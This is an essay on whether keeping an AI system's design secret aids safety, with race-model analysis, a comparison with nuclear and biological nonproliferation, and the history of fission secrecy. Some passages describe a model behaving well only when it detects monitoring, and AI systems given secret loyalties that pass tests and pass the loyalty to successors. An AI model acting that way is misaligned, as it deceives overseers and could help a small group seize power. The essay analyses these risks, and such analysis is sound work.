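# Keeping the Design of a Superintelligence Secret: What It Can Do for Safety, Compared with Nuclear and Biological Nonproliferation

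## What would be kept secret, from whom, and why

A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual field. None is known to exist yet, but Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think one may arrive as early as 2027. It would give its builders great power, and they might not be able to control it. One proposal for reducing the danger is to keep the design secret so that competitors cannot copy it. The obvious precedent is the atomic bomb, and governments have tried for decades to stop both nuclear and biological weapons from spreading. How far the precedent applies depends on which part of an AI system a developer hides and why.

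### What there is to hide

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable at a given time. Its core is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can run the model, given enough hardware. To produce the weights, a developer needs algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The developer also needs data, which includes large amounts of text and code as well as practice tasks that reward the model for success, and compute, the processing power for training and running the model. A system's design consists of the insights, training recipe and architecture from which someone could rebuild it. The weights are separate from the design, since a thief can use them without understanding how they were made.

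Some of these parts are easier to hide than others. A developer can lock up a file, but a thief who gets to it once has everything in it. Insights are harder to protect because the people who know them talk and change jobs. Much of the data comes from the public internet. Compute is the hardest to conceal because it fills large buildings and depends on advanced chips. Chips are therefore a possible chokepoint, meaning an input that is scarce, necessary and visible enough for governments to control. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works and found several proposals to treat chips much as the nuclear regime treats uranium and plutonium.

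### Hiding a design, a capability or a defect

Design secrecy means withholding how a system is built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, practised it in autumn 2026. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

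Capability secrecy means withholding how far a developer has got and what its systems can do. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private text. This information would not help a competitor build anything, but it would help a regulator judge how close the company was to a warning threshold it had set for itself. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed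 that threshold.

Defect secrecy means withholding known faults, failed tests and accidents. If a laboratory discovered that its model behaves well only when it detects monitoring, and told nobody outside, a competitor that trains its models in a similar way might meet the same fault without warning. A company can warn others about defects without showing attackers where to look, as Anthropic did in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei added that the scale was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

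In practice the acts are hard to separate, because evidence of how fast a laboratory is moving often reveals how it does so. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's account by saying that publication risked giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. He also accepted, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. So the public lost evidence about capability as a side effect of keeping the design from rivals.

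A developer may want to keep secrets from rival companies, foreign intelligence services or terrorists, but it can still share them with an inspector. Anthropic gave METR access to much of what it withheld from everyone else, which means that everyone else has to trust METR.

### Three aims that people run together

People who favour secrecy may want to keep a dangerous tool from others. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but someone who steals the model's weights can remove the refusals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and added that any new weapons a superintelligence invented could spread to dozens of rogue states.

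Another aim of secrecy is to protect the first developer's lead over the next. A developer whose rivals are a year behind can stop for six months to test a worrying model, but it probably won't if they are only a month behind. Developers do sometimes use their leads this way. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this remark with some scepticism.

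The remaining aim is to make the system itself safe. This depends largely on alignment, meaning that the system pursues what its developers intend, including when no one is observing it.

Secrecy directly helps only to deny others the design and to preserve the developer's lead. It does not by itself make a model aligned, because a model's goals don't depend on whether a competitor has seen its design. A lead can give the developer time for alignment work, but this helps only if the developer uses the time for that work and the work succeeds before the time runs out. As a partial exception, Aschenbrenner notes that a computing cluster with no outside connection, built to keep thieves out, could also help keep a misaligned model in. However, the isolation would provide that protection even if the design were public.

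Secrecy can also make alignment harder, because fewer outsiders can check the system and safety techniques spread more slowly. The slower spread is a problem for Anthropic. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its founding strategy includes publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. A developer can try to publish safety methods and hide whatever makes models more capable, but if a technique improves both safety and capability, the developer has to choose whether to publish it.

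### What changes when AI does the designing

An AI-built system is one designed mainly by AI systems doing AI research, with people supervising or no longer following each step. In a laboratory run by people, the design is spread across documents, code and what many people know. An AI system that can do the research carries the relevant skill in its weights. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without the underlying recipe would have done little for China. But a thief who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could immediately use it to produce the designs. The distinction between weights and design, which is useful today, would then partly break down.

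Fewer people would also need to know the secret. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens at a given laboratory need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, and the number could fall further if AI systems do the implementing. A rival would then have fewer employees to hire or bribe, but there would also be fewer who might notice a problem and speak up.

Secrecy offers little protection against a competitor who independently rediscovers the same insight. Human researchers already reach the same ideas at about the same time, and a competitor whose own AI system can run experiments day and night may do so even sooner.

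The last change is that if no person follows each step, perhaps nobody fully understands the design, including the developer. The company would then be guarding something it cannot explain, and it might be unable to tell which parts are dangerous to reveal or which contain a fault. This problem gets worse over time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems) that a more capable model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner, and each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build its successor.

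The most quoted figure on how near this is comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's own post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share below 1% in February. Work that Claude "leads" is still supervised by humans. Anthropic chose that definition itself and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The steep rise is probably real in some form, but I would not rely on the exact percentage.

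METR's assessment is the best outside check so far. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main findings and their limits. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. Researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

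The doubling could be an overestimate, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. It could be an underestimate if automation keeps compounding. Employees' impressions were much higher, up to twelve times faster with the newest internal model, but these came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. They also describe individuals' work, which can speed up without the whole company speeding up as much.

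Anthropic has since gone further than METR's measurements, telling investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." This evidence suggests that AI already does a large share of the work of building AI, under human direction. A fully AI-built system is a near prospect that the developers themselves take seriously.

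### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for secrecy in 2024, when he thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, could arrive around 2027. He assumed that superintelligence would decide military competition between states. If so, a laboratory that cannot protect its model weights would give the same military advantage to whoever steals them, however much its own country invests. He most feared that China would steal a model just as AI research became automated. China could then use it to start its own runaway improvement, and both sides would race through the most dangerous period with no time for precautions.

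He considered algorithmic secrets even more urgent to protect than weights. By his calculation, algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year, which compounds to about a hundred over four years. A country that kept its insights to itself could gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute, whereas he estimated that export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' costs. He also expected developers to run short of training data, so that simply enlarging existing models would stop working. They were already developing methods to get past that limit, so waiting to impose secrecy until the finished system existed would be too late to protect those methods.

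As evidence that such secrets can be kept, he pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an hour's conversation could reveal a firm's whole advantage. He thought companies would need government help to resist serious espionage by a state, with vetted staff and isolated data centres.

Some objected that security slows research. He replied that this gives each laboratory a reason to avoid it, but that the country as a whole is better off progressing at 90% speed and keeping the results than progressing at full speed and letting a rival take them. Others held that the United States would stay ahead even with leaks. He answered that China might build power plants and data centres faster, and that the size of the lead matters as much as its existence, since one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right and one to two months would leave none.

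This is a strong argument for denying rivals the crucial insights and for protecting a lead. For alignment, secrecy gives the leader little besides time, and the argument assumes the leader will use that time well. It also depends heavily on the assumption that rivals who cannot steal the insights will not find them on their own. If rivals can rediscover them in a few months, the hundredfold advantage shrinks to whatever the leader can gain from a few months' head start.

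### What has happened since 2024

Anthropic, at least, has adopted part of the programme. It has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). All of this is the company's own account. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they did not see the original date and will not see the new one.

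The lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for has not appeared. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, about half the margin that Aschenbrenner thought safety required, and says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The small gap between the countries does not prove espionage, because published research, rediscovery and distillation would also narrow it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities.

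Faster progress also changes how useful a lead is. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead represents as much improvement in capability as a one-year lead did before, so the leader is further ahead of its rivals. But a safety test that takes people three months still takes three months, and by the time it ends, the models may have improved twice as much as they would have before. Unless AI speeds up safety work to the same degree, a lead of fixed length provides less safety than it used to.

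Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls, but he no longer thinks being ahead is enough. He has called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself and how fast frontier AI advances overall.

### The nuclear and biological comparisons

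A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, export controls, inspections and bargains that limit how many actors hold a dangerous technology. The nuclear regime relies above all on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other, and both are difficult to make, so inspectors can keep track of the material even though the basic physics has long been public. Scientists tried secrecy earlier, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on fission before anyone had built a bomb. Scholars still disagree about how much this achieved. Hatz reports one study that found limited or ambiguous success and another that stressed how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, despite its security.

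Biological weapons require no material that can be controlled as tightly as enriched uranium. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, a small sample can multiply, and the equipment for growing them also makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but did not set up a body of inspectors. Governments and scientists therefore depend more on export controls, laboratory rules and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and occasionally on withholding research results. The need for tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from each other rather than from written instructions, is a further barrier. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training a frontier model requires something scarce, in this case chips, but it resembles biological weapons in that a stolen copy of the weights is easy to reproduce.

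## Race models and when hiding a design lowers risk

Protecting a lead makes the world safer only if a developer with a comfortable lead takes more care than one with a rival close behind. Economists and political scientists have examined this idea with race models, in which each developer wants to finish first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers use the models to calculate what each developer would do if it expected the others to act in their own interests too. Nobody has measured the quantities that go into these models, so they can't provide an estimate of how likely a real disaster is, but they are useful for checking which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

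### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest version of the race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 that chooses safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.0 that chooses safety 0.3 and scores 0.7.

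The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster hurts everyone equally. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The higher the maximum capability µ, the less skimping on safety helps a team win. A team gains at most one point by giving up all safety, so if capabilities range from 0 to 10, the more capable team will usually win whatever the others do. If they range from 0 to 0.5, even a very weak team can win by giving up enough safety.

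Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

With two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, so it gains 0.005s. But the chance of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain equals the loss only at s = 1. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

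With private information, a team's equilibrium safety level is its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a team with capability 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 because it will probably win anyway, while a team with capability 0.4 chooses only 0.2 to improve its chance of winning. The more capable team still always wins, so the most dangerous races are between two weak teams. The average risk over all possible pairs is 1/3.

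With public information, the outcome depends on the gap between the teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. Its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.3, which gives the rival nearly a 30% chance of success. The rival prefers that to losing, because at this level of enmity it gains nothing from the leader's success. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety level to 0.5, where the rival could overtake it only by abandoning safety. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

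The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity is high and capability matters a lot, public knowledge is the most dangerous condition. Under private information, risk is high only when both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows, but under public information it is high whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. When enmity is low, as in the last row, public knowledge is safer than private because a team that can see it is behind has less reason to take risks.

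### Hiding progress and hiding the design

No developer can choose the no-information condition, because it can't forget its own test results. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. Today's laboratories measure their models constantly, so the realistic choice is between private and public information.

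That comparison concerns secrecy about capabilities. In the public condition, teams learn how good their rivals are but not how to build what their rivals have built. The extra danger arises when a leader sees a competitor close behind, or a competitor sees that the leader is within reach. Publishing test results would create this condition even if the training recipe stayed secret, while publishing only the recipe wouldn't create it directly.

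Design secrecy can widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, and in the model a wider gap makes the leader more careful when information is public. With e = 1, a leader that doubles its lead from 0.25 to 0.5 also doubles its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. Design secrecy can also keep some competitors out of the race. Increasing the number of teams from two to five, with e = 1 and µ = 2 as before, raises the risk from 0% to 60% with no information, from 33% to 67% with private information and from 42% to 67% with public information. However, if information is private and capability matters enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

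So the model supports both kinds of secrecy in some circumstances, but for different reasons, and the famous result about the danger of information supports only capability secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that locking up such knowledge can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the side with the lower score win some of the time. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

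P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m at 2, a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time. With m at 10, it wins 99% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when they are improving a known design.

In most cases the risk grows with m, because skimping on safety is more tempting when it reliably brings victory. The value of m also determines whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. In the paper's main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As m falls and luck matters more, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because skimping no longer helps them much. The change is slower under private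 information, because a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks it would give up if it knew.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how this can happen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented this build-up. They contrast the missile race with the case of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

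These cases show that states react to what they believe about each other. They are weak evidence for the model, though, because they were chosen to illustrate it and because the missile case is about how many weapons a country built rather than how carefully it built them.

If the result carries over to AI, capability secrecy is easiest to defend late in a close race between bitter rivals, when everyone can see how to finish. But that is also when a government would most need to know what the leading system can do. The model includes no government or inspector, so it doesn't account for this drawback.

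Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since the eventual loser's tests during the race can go wrong too. When the loser's precautions also count, each side benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. At maximum enmity and with no information, the equilibrium safety level falls by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, unless the level was already at its ceiling. Design secrecy may therefore have another advantage, because a competitor that never gets the design won't run the dangerous test.

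### The laggard that gambles

Under some conditions, a wider lead makes matters worse rather than better, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time in three steps. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Below that level, the risk of disaster depends on how close the deployed version is to the limit of the state's knowledge.

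The model shows how the size of the knowledge gap between two states affects their behaviour, but it has no bearing on capability secrecy because both states can always see how much the other knows. A state that is behind can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge, whereas after catching up it can build something equally powerful and much safer. In one of the paper's examples, an attempt by the state that is behind causes a disaster with probability 0.11. If it caught up first, the probability for the same attempt would be 0.01.

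Whether the laggard risks deploying before it is safe depends on how much it hates to lose (its enmity) and how well its less advanced technology works. If both are high enough, it takes the risk, and a gap between the two states is more dangerous than a tie. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, it waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If enmity is very low, both states wait until deployment is safe.

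In Armstrong's model the laggard never has this choice, because the leader always wins in equilibrium and only has to avoid giving the laggard a chance to overtake. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can win by acting first, even while it is technologically behind. A moderate lead over a capable and hostile rival may therefore be the worst outcome of design secrecy, since the rival is too far behind to compete safely but close enough to try. Secrecy would have to set the rival back so far that it had no hope of winning by gambling. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this result too generally and suggest that reducing enmity may do more good than changing the gap.

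They also consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two hostile states at the same level of knowledge would take fewer risks than if one lagged behind. But openness would also help states that had been too weak to compete, and a state with a temporary advantage would have reason to exploit it before losing it. Overall, openness could raise or lower the risk.

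Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side is better off keeping to it. The leader must have kept some discoveries secret to have anything to offer, but it must also be willing to share them.

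### Which information to share

Bostrom (2017) considered each kind of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and expected open source code and open science to narrow a lead the most. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can come close to the state of the art. A leader in that position can't pause, because a competitor would overtake it, and can't accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker, even temporarily.

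Losing the pause is especially serious if some safety work can't start until the system exists. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is fully functional. With many close competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the method. The mechanism is the same as in the race models, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular equation.

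Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a developer's goals and governance, since a competitor that expects to share the benefits of a rival's success has less reason to rush. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it helps society prepare and fund safety work when the risk is near, but in some models it also makes the race worse.

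Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques conflicts with a finding by Stafford and colleagues that better safety techniques can backfire, an effect they call risk compensation. In one illustration with fairly low enmity, a risk above about 20% per attempt deters both states from using the most powerful version they could build. If research reduces that risk to 16%, both use it immediately, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. The problem is smaller at high enmity, because the states were already willing to use the dangerous version and safety research makes it less dangerous. Leading AI laboratories already release their most capable models within months of building them, so they seem closer to that situation, and Bostrom's advice probably holds for them. It is less clear whether it holds for a system so dangerous that everyone is currently holding back.

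Bostrom suggests that losing outside checks hurts safety more than capability, because developers get less objective feedback about safety and can fool themselves about it more easily. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may also care more about safety as a public good than insiders who profit from performance. But they may need access to the system itself, not only to a description of safety methods. Design secrecy could, however, make laboratories work more independently and so reduce the risk that they copy the same hidden flaw from each other, though they might still converge on similar designs.

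If superintelligence is far away, secrecy now gains little, because whatever developers publish today will have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could therefore start open and stop publishing later. But Bostrom points out that a developer who is free to do this hasn't really promised to share anything.

### Who holds the secret

Many people object to secrecy because of who would end up in control. In *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote that it is justified to fear concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how a small group might use such power to take over a state, including an established democracy.

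Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that replace these people could remove that check and could all be loyal to one leader. A leader might also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system passes its tests but later acts for one person. That system could pass the loyalty on to later systems it helps design. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems for planning, weapons design or hacking. Davidson and colleagues think that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. All of this requires AI far more capable than existed when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

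Secrecy could make it easier for a small group to seize power using AI. Executives or officials could demand exclusive access on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real precaution from a pretext. A secret loyalty built into the AI is easier to hide if nobody else may examine the training data and code. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier, which could result from a very successful policy of design secrecy. A long lead makes the leader careful in Armstrong's model, but it also leaves everyone else less able to resist the leader.

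One reply is that weak security would give the system to whoever could steal it and had the hardware to run it, possibly a hostile government, rather than spread power to the public. Davidson and colleagues accept this point. They recommend information security strong enough to hold even against a company's own senior executives, partly because a stolen or privately accessed model without safeguards could help with a coup. They also want companies to disclose what their models can do, which rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the models. So they oppose secret capabilities and exclusive use, but they can accept a secret design as long as independent auditors may inspect it.

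Bostrom replies that it can also be dangerous for many actors to hold a technology. If a future technology, such as an engineered microbe that is easy to release and very hard to stop, gives attackers a large advantage over defenders, the chance that someone uses it rises with the number of actors who have it. Openness also doesn't reliably protect against small groups. If everybody shares the same ideas and the last step is a single insight, a small team could take that step, whereas closed development favours large organisations that can make all the discoveries themselves.

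Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed protections on the way to taking control, and that an auditor far behind the project technologically may not find a well-hidden loyalty. It would be safer to set up the outside access before a project gets far ahead, while other people still have the power to insist on it.

### A worked example with two risks

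A small calculation shows how the benefits and costs of design secrecy compare. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose the holder of a secret design has a probability of 0.10 of causing a disaster with its own system, and a competitor has a probability of 0.30 of causing one. If the two risks are independent, a disaster is avoided only when both avoid it, so the total risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 0.37.

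Suppose secrecy keeps important insights from the competitor and cuts the competitor's risk to 0.10. The total risk falls to 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19, about half the earlier total. Even perfect secrecy can't reduce it below 0.10, because the holder's own system still has its original risk.

Secrecy may also weaken outside checks and so increase the holder's risk. If secrecy cuts the competitor's risk from 0.30 to 0.10, the total returns to 0.37 when the holder's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and beyond that point secrecy increases the total risk. If secrecy cuts the competitor's risk only to 0.25, it does so once the holder's risk exceeds 0.16.

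The holder might instead use its lead to make its system safer. If it halves its own risk to 0.05 while secrecy holds the competitor's at 0.10, the total risk is 0.145. But if the competitor builds the same system two years later with the same lack of care, secrecy has only postponed its 0.30 risk, unless someone has used the two years to find and share better safety methods or to stop the competitor by other means.

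The assumption of independence is questionable, since similar designs may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the holder fails only when the competitor also fails, and the total risk starts at 0.30 rather than 0.37. If the failures continue to overlap completely, the break-even point for the holder's own risk stays at 0.30.

### When the models favour secrecy

Taken together, these arguments support keeping a design secret under fairly demanding conditions:

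- Competitors can't soon steal, rediscover or replace the hidden insights. How long real leads last is an empirical question. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that even security like that of Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory, would leave rivals close behind, with very little time for safety work.
- The lead is large enough to discourage the laggard, or enmity is low enough that the laggard won't gamble.
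- The leader spends the extra time on safety, and safety methods still reach the competitors that will eventually build similar systems.
- Independent people can inspect the system and have enough power to act on what they find.

The case for capability secrecy is narrower. It applies only to what rivals know, and only when the race is close and decisive and enmity is high. None of the models supports hiding a known fault.

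The models also leave out several things that could change these conclusions. They don't include spies or rivals that sabotage a leader they can't catch. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, competitors' capabilities are fixed, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, everyone's knowledge grows at the same rate. But if AI systems do the research, a leader may pull further ahead the longer it leads, so small early differences in secrecy could have large effects later. The models also treat enmity as fixed, although secrecy may increase it by making rivals suspicious.

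The most doubtful assumption is that developers know how safe their systems are. In all three models, developers choose a level of risk and get exactly that level. A real developer that chooses a risk of 0.10 might be running a risk of 0.30 because nobody inside has noticed a fault, and a longer lead won't make it more careful if it believes it has already been careful enough.

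## What nuclear secrecy delayed and what it did not

The race models assume that a hidden design stays hidden for some time, but they can't be used to estimate how long. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of governments trying to keep a design hidden. Historians can trace how that secret escaped, but a single case shows only what is possible, not how often secrecy works, and a weapon built during a world war may be unusual in ways that nobody can correct for. The case still allows some comparisons. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats it as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb and learned the same facts at different times and by different routes.

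### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which makes a bomb conceivable. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who later led the campaign for secrecy, thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone identified fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues found scientific secrecy alien and suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

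German chemists discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used private papers and interviews to piece together what happened next. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on restrictions. No cable came for weeks, and in March 1939 the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

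Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan got surprisingly far. Fermi gave way to the majority, two prominent British physicists supported it, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr in Denmark went along despite his doubts.

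Joliot-Curie refused in April. He believed in open science on principle. His team doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees had proposed. If someone broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps research funding. They also thought that private copies would reach Germany anyway and that a bomb was many years off. A misleading news release had led them to think that the important facts were already coming out in America. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and it prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

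It is hard to say how much Joliot-Curie's agreement would have achieved. Within about a week of the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction, so Ord thinks the idea was very easy to find by then. The measurement was harder, and only a few laboratories could have made it. The pact might therefore have kept the result secret for a while, which matters because physicists went to their governments in response to that result.

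Self-censorship worked better in 1940, when Europe was at war. Szilard held back his paper on reactors. Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement showing that graphite was suitable for building a reactor. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to delay a paper predicting what turned out to be plutonium, which offered an easier route to a bomb. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result without seeing the connection, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks American physicists had set up a complete system of censorship without any government involvement.

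Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement is the best evidence that withholding papers mattered. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, abandoned it and relied on heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and Ord points out that the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too. The secrecy also affected an ally, since the British had got graphite wrong as well and didn't learn of their mistake until the Americans told them.

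Ord's dates for the idea of a plutonium bomb show that how long a secret lasts depends greatly on who is looking for it. The Americans had the idea in May 1940 and kept it secret. The Germans worked it out for themselves two months later, and the British did so early in 1941. The Soviets learned of it from spies, but not until 1943, nearly three years after the Americans had it.

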